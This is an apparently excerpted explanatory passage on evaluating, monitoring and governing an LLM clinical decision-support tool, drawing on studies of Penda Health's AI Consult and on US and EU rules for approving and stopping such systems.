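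Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend conversations with scripted patient replies, so that a chatbot can ask its questions before anyone scores its advice. Forced answers are less of a problem for the clinic network because its system has to either flag a visit or not. The network should learn from this dispute to count distinct situations. Sixteen versions of the same overdose, with different names and clinics, are useful for finding bias but provide almost no information about how its system handles other drugs.

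Newer models may do better. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, researchers tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The questions differed from those in the *Nature Medicine* study, so the figures don't measure how much ChatGPT Health has improved.

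### Gradual decline through approved updates

Even with a good test, a system can get worse over successive updates if the network compares each new version only with the previous one. Suppose the rule allows an update to lose up to one percentage point of sensitivity, perhaps in exchange for lower costs or fewer false alarms. If the first version has a sensitivity of 80% and each update loses one point, every update passes, and after ten updates the system is at 70% without anyone having decided that this is acceptable.

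Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be about as good as the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied how bio-creep could affect medical software that changes after approval. They simulated a rule that accepted an update if neither sensitivity nor specificity (the share of safe cases the system correctly leaves unflagged) fell by more than 5 points and at least one improved.

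A developer can satisfy this requirement while making the system worse. In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the two measures took turns, so both fell by 1.25 points every two updates. When the simulated regulator compared each update only with the latest approved version, both measures ended up significantly below their starting values. A developer may cause such a decline without being dishonest, for example by trying to make the system cheaper or simpler.

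The network can prevent this by also comparing each update with a fixed original version. If it also requires every version to stay within two points of version A's 80%, the updates to 79% and 78% pass and the update to 77% fails. Comparison with the original is also easier because small declines add up to a larger one, which takes less data to detect. Measuring a one-point difference to within a point either way would take about 2,300 serious errors, nearly five months' worth, if the two versions disagreed on 6% of them. A ten-point decline would be obvious in a single month.

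The original shouldn't be the only benchmark, however. If the system improves from 80% to 90%, an update that takes it back to 79% would still pass a comparison with the original, and the network would lose all its gains. In another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, where updates first improved and then alternately declined and improved, the rule that used only the original performed about as badly as approving everything. They recommend comparing each update with all previously approved versions, on newly collected data, and limiting the expected number of bad approvals over a period. Without such a limit, the risk of a bad approval grows with the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable update, and a developer submits ten such updates, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

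Stricter rules also delay some good updates. In the simulation with alternating updates, comparing only with the latest version gave the best average performance because it approved improvements more readily. Feng and colleagues still conclude that their rules prevent most of the decline without greatly reducing the chance of approving a real improvement.

Those guarantees assume that patients and their illnesses stay much the same, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out. If the clinic network opens its children's branch, version A's old 80% is no longer a fair benchmark. The network should run version A again on the new held-out visits and compare the other versions with that result. (A later section covers results after release, including changes in how staff respond to flags.)

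An operator that rents its LLM can't rerun version A once the supplier shuts down the model. Before the shutdown date, the network should run version A on its newest held-out visits and save every output, so that it can still compare later versions with version A on those visits. That comparison will become less relevant as patients and guidelines change, and the network will have to rely more on the minimum results in its acceptance standard.

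## Monitoring the system in use and keeping feedback reliable

A version that passes every test can still fail in the clinics if staff ignore its flags or follow the wrong ones. After release, the clinic network also relies on feedback from daily use, which is easier to misread than results on held-out cases. AI Consult, the traffic-light tool at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, illustrates both problems. Researchers have studied it from its first version to a randomised trial.

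### How clinicians changed AI Consult

Penda introduced AI Consult in February 2024. In the first version, clinicians clicked a button when they wanted the LLM's opinion on a visit. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, analysed the logs and interviewed staff. Clinicians had complained early on that the answers were too long, so Penda added a prompt that limited answers to one paragraph, and 61% of requests used it. Use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. But clinicians often skipped it when a case looked familiar, so it could not catch mistakes in cases they felt sure about.

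The second version, from January 2025, checks every visit in the background. Korom and colleagues describe how Penda first called the LLM when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient and were uncomfortable taking them back, so Penda moved the check to when a clinician finishes filling in a field, such as the diagnosis. The first design also showed only red pop-ups. Penda added a yellow bell for moderate concerns, which clinicians can open or ignore. It also added a green tick, because clinicians who saw no alert had been waiting in case one was still coming.

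Penda tuned the alerts mainly by changing the explanations and examples in the prompt. It added examples in which missing vital signs trigger a red alert, since clinicians need vital signs to choose tests and make a diagnosis. It relaxed the rules on patients' histories because clinicians would have had to change their note-taking too drastically to meet them. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the tool in live use also raised alerts when blood pressure was missing from children's visits, although Penda doesn't routinely measure it in children. Penda's staff also watched clinicians at work in every clinic and found that feedback was arriving late because the system slowed down when many people used it at once. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

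Many clinicians still ignored the red alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. The rate was 35–40% at first, both for clinicians who saw the alerts and for a comparison group whose alerts the software logged but did not show. Penda then appointed a strong clinician at each clinic to coach colleagues, discussed real cases in training sessions, and showed each clinician who had the tool their own rate and how it ranked. The rate for clinicians with the tool fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at 40%.

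The coaching worked, but the rate is a risky target because a clinician can clear a red alert by correcting the prescription or just by rewording the note. A clinician who is right to disagree with the tool also gets a worse score. One complained that the tool marked injections red even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting everything. If the clinic network ranks its staff by this rate, it should leave out overrides that a reviewer considers justified.

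### The 2025 quality-improvement study

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, graded the notes of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the seven-week main period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the month before, when Penda was still fixing the software and had not started coaching, the reductions were 6% and 4%, which could have been due to chance.

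The study also reports that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. Together with the 13%, this implies that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. This is a worthwhile improvement, but by the graders' standard, almost half of all visits still contained a treatment error. The graders also often disagreed. When two physicians graded the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

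OpenAI supplied the LLM, paid for the study, selected the graders and took part in the analysis and reporting. Random assignment and blind grading limit how much this could have biased the result, but the study was not independent.

Penda's staff also called patients eight days after the visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer.

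### The 2026 randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether patients did better with AI Consult in a cluster-randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomly assigned patients in groups, each made up of one clinician's patients. AI Consult was available to 52 clinicians and switched off for 51. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

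The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the possible failures without knowing which group each patient was in. They found 102 failures among 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 among 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

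The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 with it and 585 without. An invented example with two clinics shows how such an imbalance can reverse a comparison.

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
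| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic X, sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic Y, healthier patients | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 31 of 1,400 (2.2%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of the patients it was used for come from the clinic with sicker people. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide in the real trial, though still uncertain. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

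The researchers had planned the trial to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, and it was too small to detect a modest effect reliably. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* quotes a co-author's estimate that detecting one would take about 139,000 people. It also describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures but doesn't mention that the raw count was slightly higher with the tool.

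The secondary outcomes were mixed. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the expert panel gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians who had AI Consult. Clinicians with and without the tool showed no clear difference in how they prescribed antibiotics for fever, treated high blood pressure or diagnosed malnutrition, and their patients were equally satisfied. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the LLM cost. Fourteen patients in the AI Consult group and 17 in the comparison group died or went to hospital. With so few cases, the results are compatible with the tool greatly reducing the odds of these outcomes or almost doubling them. The paper's abstract describes the tool as safe, but the trial couldn't rule out rare harms, as the discussion section acknowledges.

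The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

Both studies tested GPT-4o, which newer models have superseded. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time. A newer model might give better advice, but clinicians would still have to notice and act on it.

### When graded errors and patient outcomes disagree

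In both studies, physicians who read the notes judged care to be better with AI Consult, but neither study showed that patients recovered better. Both findings can be true because most primary care patients recover despite a mistake. Suppose one treatment error in 50 leads to treatment failure. Cutting errors from 57% to 49% of visits would then prevent about one and a half failures per 1,000 patients, an effect the trial could neither detect nor rule out.

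A less comforting explanation is that the tool improves notes more than care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined patients, wrote a care plan, and revised it after feedback from an LLM. A physician then examined and treated the same patients, and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians, who had only the written notes, preferred the plans revised with the LLM. The physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The laboratory results were similar. The LLM led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to order more tests for urinary infections and anaemia that came back negative. They didn't detect significantly more of these conditions.

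The same thing may not have happened in Nairobi, because the Nigerian health workers' plans had no effect on patients' care, and the health workers would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. But graders' scores can rise without better decisions, and there is a hint of this in Penda's data too. Korom and colleagues found a 22% reduction in treatment errors when GPT-4.1 graded the visits, compared with 13% when physicians graded them. They suggest that clinicians who receive feedback from an LLM may learn to write notes that LLMs score highly.

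Outcomes can also mislead. In the 2025 study, 8% of patients who received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for care, compared with 12% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients were judging their care by whether they got the medicine they wanted. An operator that measured quality only by how many patients went elsewhere would reward bad prescribing.

Penda has a reasonable case for keeping a tool that costs 4 cents per patient, has shown no clear sign of harm and may help a little, but it has no basis yet for telling patients they will recover better. Penda should likewise report graded errors and outcomes separately. It could also have a second clinician examine the patient in a small random sample of visits, which would reveal facts the first clinician never wrote down.

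### What to record

Staff can investigate an error only if the log records what information the system had, what it displayed and what people then did. The next table lists the main entries, with examples from Penda.

| Entry | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| Exact versions of the model, prompt, threshold and guidelines | OpenAI dates the GPT-4o release in the first study to August 2024, while the trial reports a May 2025 release |
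| Inputs at the time of each check | Clinicians edit their notes after an alert, so the final notes don't show what triggered it |
| Output, and who saw it | A settings error gave some clinicians in the trial's control group access to AI Consult |
| Final decision, with a reason for each override | Clinicians may disagree with an alert, lack the recommended drug, or not have read the alert |
| Outcomes, complaints and incidents | They can reveal problems that are missing from the notes |
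| Reviews of a random share of unflagged visits | Without them, nobody can estimate how many cases the system misses |

Missing entries can prevent reviewers from reconstructing a serious incident. During the tool's first month of live use, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts that recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Penda did not yet record whether clinicians acknowledged alerts, so its reviewers could not establish whether anyone had seen them.

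Asking clinicians why they overrode a red alert is worth the extra clicks. In the trial, the expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts. Clinicians had ignored the advice in 23% of cases and followed only part of it in 57%, and the panel considered 72% of all their decisions about the advice unjustified. Coaching might help if clinicians had misunderstood the advice, but not if the pharmacy had run out of the drug. A short menu of reasons would distinguish these cases, as long as "other" isn't the quickest option.

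An operator learns much less from thumbs-up buttons. Clinicians rated 31% of the first version's answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used that version and found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of the visits. Complaints are also too rare to measure quality. Penda received 12 patient safety reports during the ten weeks of the 2025 study, while the graders found treatment errors in about half of the visits they read. Every report still deserves an investigation, and patients need a way to file reports themselves.

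### Deciding when to review the system

The workshop participants in Jackson and colleagues' paper preferred update triggers to relying only on a fixed schedule. An update trigger is an event, agreed in advance, that obliges the group to review the system, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or the failure of a central assumption.

To notice a failed assumption, a group first has to write it down. Jackson and colleagues propose recording the assumptions behind each parameter of a risk model, along with the evidence for them and how confident the group is. When new information arrives, the people who maintain the model can look up which figures it affects. The clinic network's list might begin like this:

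| Assumption | Evidence and confidence | Trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The dose table is correct | Current national guideline; high | A new edition |
| Nurses record children's weights | One audit after the new scales arrived; medium | Weights missing from over 5% of children's visits in a month |
| The supplier's model behaves as it did in testing | 200 stored visits, rerun every week; medium | An announced change, or more changed answers than usual |
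| Clinicians read flags before the patient leaves | Two weeks of observation; low | An incident in which nobody opened the flag |

Each trigger needs a named person to watch for it and a first step, such as rerunning the held-out cases. (The next section discusses who may suspend a system.) Jackson and colleagues note that monitoring also depends on who can see the relevant information. Workshop participants worried that people who build risk models have too few resources to keep up with new risks, so it is better to keep the list of triggers short enough that someone will check it, even if it is incomplete.

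Triggers can go off by chance. If the network checks five figures every week, and each has a 5% chance of crossing its limit by chance, it will face about 13 false triggers a year. Requiring a figure to cross its limit two weeks in a row would reduce this to less than one a year, if the weekly results are independent, but it would also delay the response to a real problem by a week. An incident that seriously harms a patient should trigger a review immediately. The network should also keep an annual review, because a slow decline may never cross any limit.

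### Deference to the system's answer

Expert feedback is less useful if the experts simply accept what the system tells them. In Agweyu and colleagues' review of the first AI Consult, the final notes reflected 58% of the harmful advice, while clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. These two figures aren't quite comparable. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, many turned out to be ones where the LLM had endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could follow that advice by doing nothing, whereas beneficial advice usually required a change.

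If the network treats agreement between clinicians and the system as a sign of accuracy, it will count every mistake they share as a success, which distorts the feedback.

In the Nigerian study, Abaluck and colleagues also found little sign that health workers filtered out bad advice. The workers had learned in training to treat the LLM's feedback as potentially flawed and to adopt only advice they agreed with. They followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

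As a remedy, the network can save each clinician's decision before the system responds. AI Consult makes this easy because it waits until the clinician has filled in a field. Reviewers can then judge whether the first or the final decision was better, without seeing the alert or knowing which decision came first. Their judgments would show how many decisions went from wrong to right after an alert and how many went from right to wrong. Experts would need about 17 hours to review both versions of 100 changed decisions, at five minutes per version. The network can also test whether staff notice wrong advice by adding some to old records in a training session, but it shouldn't do this during the care of real patients.

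### Checking only the flagged cases

Suppose the network's managers, tired of false alarms, raise the threshold until the system flags only 100 visits a month. Clinicians check these and find serious errors in 90. The share of correct flags has risen from 33% in version A to 90%, and staff are pleased. But the clinics still have 500 serious errors a month, so sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 18%. The system now misses 410 errors a month, and clinicians who check only flagged visits will find none of them.

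The trial's review of AI Consult's advice has the same limitation. The panel considered 92% of the 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, which is reassuring about those alerts but doesn't measure errors in other visits. The 2025 study is more informative because its graders read a random sample of all visits. The table shows how often they found an error, by the colour of the tool's last response in each category.

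| | Red | Yellow | Green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

For diagnosis and treatment, red visits were about twice as likely as green ones to contain an error, so the colours were informative. But the graders found treatment errors in a third of the visits that the tool had left green, and for tests the error rate did not differ by colour. Finding this out required reviewing green visits as well as red ones.

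The remedy is to review a random share of the unflagged visits, using the sample sizes discussed in the previous section. For version A, reviewing 300 records at five minutes each would take 25 hours and reveal only about three missed cases. With so much work for so few errors, tired reviewers may start to skim. But after the managers raised the threshold, a sample of the same size would contain about 12 missed cases, which should be enough to alert the managers.

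### Warnings that prevent their own confirmation

A successful warning can look like a false alarm. Suppose version A correctly flags 400 dangerous prescriptions, and 40 of these patients would go to hospital if nobody acted. Clinicians correct the prescriptions and only 4 patients go. Of the 800 patients with false alarms, 8 go to hospital for unrelated reasons. The hospital admission rate is 1% in both groups, as if the system couldn't distinguish dangerous prescriptions from safe ones. Developers who used hospital records to tune the system would train it to stop flagging prescriptions like these 400.

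The number of alerts can fall because the alerts work. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red in any category fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool. The tool also ran in shadow mode for the comparison group, logging alerts without showing them, and there the share stayed at 45–50%. Penda could therefore rule out healthier patients or a less sensitive tool as the explanation. The clinicians with the tool had probably learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered alerts.

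The easier remedy is for experts to judge each warning only by what the notes contained when it appeared. This avoids the distortion, but the result depends on the notes and on experts who often disagree. To measure the effect on patients, an operator has to compare people whose clinicians see the warnings with similar people whose clinicians don't, preferably assigned at random. This requires withholding warnings that might be right from the second group's clinicians.

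During the 2025 study at Penda, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died. The clinician was in the comparison group, so nobody saw several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. Penda's reviewers thought the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care. This one case proves little, because about 40% of visits in that group ended with a red alert that was not shown, and the reviewers already knew that the patient had died.

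The main argument for withholding the alerts is that nobody knew whether they helped. Alerts can be wrong, and they take up time. The median visit lasted 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without it. Patients in the comparison group also received the care they would have had if the tool didn't exist. The argument weakens as evidence of benefit accumulates, and it is weakest for warnings of immediate danger, because a patient may die if a necessary check is missed, while an unnecessary check takes a few minutes.

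An operator could therefore show the most serious warnings to everyone and randomise only the rest, although it would then learn little about the warnings that matter most. It could also introduce the tool at a few clinics at a time, in random order, and leave it off at the others until their turn. Patients at the later clinics would still go without the tool at first, but nobody would be withholding a warning it had already produced. This comparison would take longer, and the tool's effects would be easier to confuse with those of other changes at the clinics.

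If the clinic network withholds warnings, it should follow the 2026 trial's example on consent and outside supervision. The trial asked every patient for written consent, and an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping. In the 2025 study, the ethics committee accepted patients' general consent to research with their data.

### Predictions that bring about their own outcomes

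A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose the network uses a system to predict which seriously ill patients will die even if they go to hospital. It predicts a 40% chance of death for 100 older patients and 10% for 100 younger ones, and at first both predictions are accurate. Managers then decide to give hospital beds to people with a better chance of survival, so the older patients stay at home.

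| | Older patients who die | Younger patients who die |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone goes to hospital | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Only younger patients go | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

Twenty more people die, but the system now seems better at predicting who will. A common measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen one who survived, with ties counting as half. It rises from 70% to 77%.

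Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that under general conditions, using a model can harm a group of patients even while it continues to rank them well. This mathematical result doesn't show how often hospitals cause such harm. They also showed that if a model is well calibrated both before and after people start using it, its use has not changed the outcomes it predicts. Stable calibration, which developers usually welcome, may therefore mean that a warning system isn't helping anyone.

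In this example, a calibration check would show that 60% of the older patients die instead of the predicted 40%. But developers who assumed that the patients had become sicker might raise the prediction to 60%, which would seem to strengthen the case for keeping older patients at home. The log should therefore record which treatment followed each prediction, so that the developers can see that the treatment changed along with the death rate.

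A better system would give two figures, here a 40% chance of death for older patients with hospital care and 60% without it. Managers could then see that hospital care saves 20 of every 100 older patients. They still wouldn't know how many younger patients it saves, because they have never kept any at home. Estimating both figures requires data on similar patients who did and didn't go to hospital. Old records may mislead because clinicians tend to send the sickest people, and a randomised trial is acceptable only if clinicians don't know which choice is better. For patients who clearly need a hospital, the network may have to do without an estimate of their risk at home and forbid staff to refuse a referral because of a low predicted chance of survival.

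## Who decides that an assessment is good enough

On 10,000 held-out visits containing 500 serious errors, the clinic network's version C raised 1,240 flags, of which 412 were correct. It found 42 of the 60 errors in children's visits. Somebody now has to decide whether the clinics may use it, and somebody has to be able to stop them later. This involves four separate decisions, which people tend to group together as "approval".

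| Decision | For version C | Who should make it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the evidence sound? | Did it really find 42 of the 60 errors? | Independent validators |
| Which errors are tolerable? | Is missing the other 18 acceptable? | Affected people and domain experts, within the operator's budget |
| Should it go into use? | Start on Monday, or wait for version D? | One named person at the operator |
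| When should it stop? | Does one overdosed child justify a halt? | Any of several people, acting alone |

The last column is a proposal, and in every row other people have a claim too.

### Is the evidence sound?

Developers know the system best, but they have spent months on version C and want it to pass. They can still do most of the testing if someone else picks the held-out visits and counts the results. The operator owns the records, but it may have announced a launch date, so it shouldn't pick the visits or count the results either.

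Clinicians have a better claim to decide, since only they can say whether a prescription was dangerous. But labelling cases and judging a study are different skills, and an excellent pharmacist may not notice that the developers tried 20 prompts on the same visits. Patients can seldom check the statistics, but they can correct factual errors in the notes. If the notes record that a child recovered and his mother says he spent a week in hospital, the validators should find out what happened.

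Independent validation means testing and criticism by people who neither built the system nor gain from its approval. Paying these validators could give them a stake in approving it, but a fixed fee, like the one for panel members, mostly solves this. They also know less about the system than its developers do. This matters less than it seems, because they only have to check whether its results hold up on visits the developers didn't choose, not build a better system.

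Regulators, unlike invited validators, can force an operator to hand over its data. They probably lack the staff to retest every new prompt, so they are more useful for deciding what validators must be allowed to see.

### Which errors are tolerable?

More testing can't determine whether an assessment is good enough, because that depends on how bad each error is (the problem of inductive risk). Affected people have the best claim to decide, since they live with the results, but they want different things. A parent wants every overdose caught, while a patient in the waiting room wants the clinicians to stop rereading records and see her. A panel of ten can't represent all of them, and it may ask for a system that never misses anything.

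Developers can help the panel by estimating how much work each request would add. Suppose the panel wants the system to find 80% of the serious errors in children's visits instead of 70%. The developers estimate that this would require 400 more flags a month, or about 33 hours of rereading at five minutes each. The panel can then discuss whether that time would be more useful elsewhere.

Clinicians know how much harm an overdose does, but not how a family would weigh it against a longer wait. They also disagree with each other, as the thresholds of 5% to 40% for ovarian tumours showed. They should therefore share this decision with the panel. The operator pays for the rereading, so it can reasonably cap the number of flags, for example at 1,300 a month. If it also set the pass mark, it could save money by putting patients at greater risk.

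Regulators answer to elected governments and can set minimum standards for everyone, although these tend to be vague. Developers have no special claim to decide what is good enough, but they end up deciding if nobody else does, because the software needs some threshold. Validators should decline to set the threshold if asked, because they would then be testing the system against their own preferences.

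Only the people who set the standard should be able to waive it. Suppose the supplier is about to shut down the LLM behind version C. The replacement passes every condition except the one on children, where it finds 41 of 60 errors (68%). The old spot checks found 24. A waiver is sensible because the children would be worse off without it. But the operator shouldn't grant it alone. The panel and the clinicians can grant it for, say, two months, and write down why.

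### Should it go into use?

The decision that an assessment is good enough belongs to the operator, which employs the staff, controls the workflow and will have to answer for the result. One person should make it, such as the network's medical director, because it is hard to find out later who was responsible for a committee's decision. The operator may also gain most from a release, so its power needs a limit. The director may reject a version that met the standard, but needs a waiver to release one that failed it.

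Developers should be free to withhold a version they believe is faulty, and clinicians should be free to overrule flags they think are wrong. Validators can block a release by finding the evidence unsound, but they shouldn't give the final approval, because next year they would have to criticise their own decision. A regulator would add a decision-maker with nothing to gain from sales. But regulatory approval is slow, and a supplier may replace an LLM at three months' notice.

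Affected people could also hold a veto. In Amsterdam, the council of welfare recipients asked the city to stop, but the city went ahead. People who bear a system's burdens and can't opt out have a strong claim to more power than that council had.

On the other hand, a small unelected panel could block a system that would help thousands of people outside it. This becomes more likely when several groups each hold a veto. If five groups each have an independent one-in-five chance of rejecting a good system, only about a third of good systems will be approved. A veto also keeps the existing arrangement in place, which in Amsterdam was a group of caseworkers with biases of their own.

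Who decides should depend on what the system does to people. A fraud model leads to investigations of people who never asked for them, which seems to justify a full veto or a binding vote by an elected council. Version C offers patients a second look at their prescriptions, so a power to delay is probably enough. The panel can hold up the release for 60 days and demand a public answer to its objections. Patients who don't want an LLM to read their notes can also opt out individually, which protects them more directly than a panel's vote.

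### When should it stop?

Stopping a system should be easier than starting it, because the people who notice a failure first are often junior. A duty pharmacist who sees version C pass three overdoses in one morning should be able to stop it without finding the medical director. Developers need to be able to stop it for technical faults, and validators for failed tests. The operator may put off a halt because it is embarrassing, so some failures should trigger one automatically. Regulators can order a halt that the operator doesn't want, but they usually learn of the problem late. Patients may learn of it first, so a complaint of serious harm should go the same day to someone who can stop the system.

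Halts also do harm. Version C finds 412 serious errors a month and the spot checks found 200, so each day without version C leaves about seven more errors undiscovered. If anyone could stop the system for any length of time, one nervous manager might do more harm by halting it than the fault would. A halt by one person could therefore lapse after 48 hours unless the medical director confirms it. After a confirmed halt, the director should restart the system only once the validators have examined the cause.

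### Independent challenge in US banks

In 2011, US bank supervisors issued a letter, SR 11-7, with guidance on who should check models. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", in which objective experts criticise a model and get it changed. These experts need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. Standing is easy to overlook. If a validator reports that some of version C's test patients were also in the revision cases, but nobody has to respond, the clinics will still start on Monday.

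The guidance lets a bank use its own staff as validators, since the quality of the work depends on its rigour and not on how the bank is organised. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may begin use before validation if it informs those concerned and adds controls, such as limits on use. When a vendor withholds its code or data, the bank must still understand the product and monitor its results.

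This guidance does not formally apply to LLMs. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's use of logistic regression to predict loan defaults but, oddly, not its use of an LLM to read the same applications and estimate the same risk.

The footnote leaves this gap to each bank's own risk management and governance. That is weak protection, but the difference from other models is smaller than it seems, because SR 26-2 isn't enforceable for them either. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, announced plans to ask for information on how banks use AI,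 including generative AI. Singapore is stricter. According to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), its financial institutions are accountable for the AI in their services, even when another company develops or runs it.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep control over medical software without reviewing every update. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the product. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new submission. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later.

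A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, and which results it has to meet. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. For the clinic network, a plan might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Changes | Adopt new editions of the national dose table; move the threshold between 8% and 12% |
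| Protocol | Test on fresh held-out visits against the full acceptance standard and all earlier approved versions |
| Impact | A new table may cause extra flags for older drugs; a higher threshold may miss more errors in children |

The plan would not cover using version C to let some prescriptions skip the pharmacist's check, because that would change the purpose. It also would not cover any update that failed its tests.

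In terms of the four decisions, the regulator decides in advance which evidence will count and which results are tolerable, and the manufacturer then decides when to release. This saves time, but a weak test in the plan will let through weak updates for years. Small declines can also add up, as the simulations of bio-creep showed. US law guards against one version of this problem by requiring that a later product seeking clearance by comparison with an updated device be compared with the version from before the planned changes.

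LLMs fit this scheme awkwardly. The FDA wants specific changes that the manufacturer can test, but an operator that rents an LLM may not know what its supplier changed. The network could write a plan that allows "any replacement model that passes the full test", but this would approve the test more than any specific change, so the plan's safety would depend on how thorough the test is.

### The EU's AI Act

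The EU's AI Act gives most of these decisions to the provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name. Providers of high-risk systems must run a risk management process throughout the system's life and test the system against measures and thresholds they defined beforehand. They must also consider whether it is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but doesn't specify by whom, so in practice the provider decides. For most listed high-risk uses outside biometrics, the provider also checks its own compliance.

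These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as decisions on welfare benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as toys.

The Act calls the operator a deployer. The next table shows how much each duty involves affected people.

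| Duty | Who carries it out | Part played by affected people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management | Provider | None required, though the provider has to consider vulnerable groups |
| Human oversight | Provider designs it, deployer assigns trained staff with authority | None; the staff must be able to overrule or stop the system |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers, before first use | The deployer describes who may suffer harm and how they can complain; asking them is optional |
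| Notice and explanation | Deployer | People learn that the system helped make a decision about them, and can demand an explanation of some harmful decisions |
| Post-market monitoring | Provider | None required, though their complaints to the authorities may reveal problems |

Employers also have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, comes closest to providing for participation. It suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups in the impact assessment, but a recital doesn't create a duty. If Amsterdam introduced a new welfare model in 2028, it would have to tell applicants about it and list the possible harms, but the Act wouldn't require it to get their consent.

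The rules on stopping a system are stronger. A deployer that has reason to think a system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. The authorities can order its withdrawal. Providers must generally report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died.

The Act also resembles the FDA's scheme in how it treats changes planned in advance. A substantial modification requires a new compliance check, but for systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider set out in the original check don't count as substantial.

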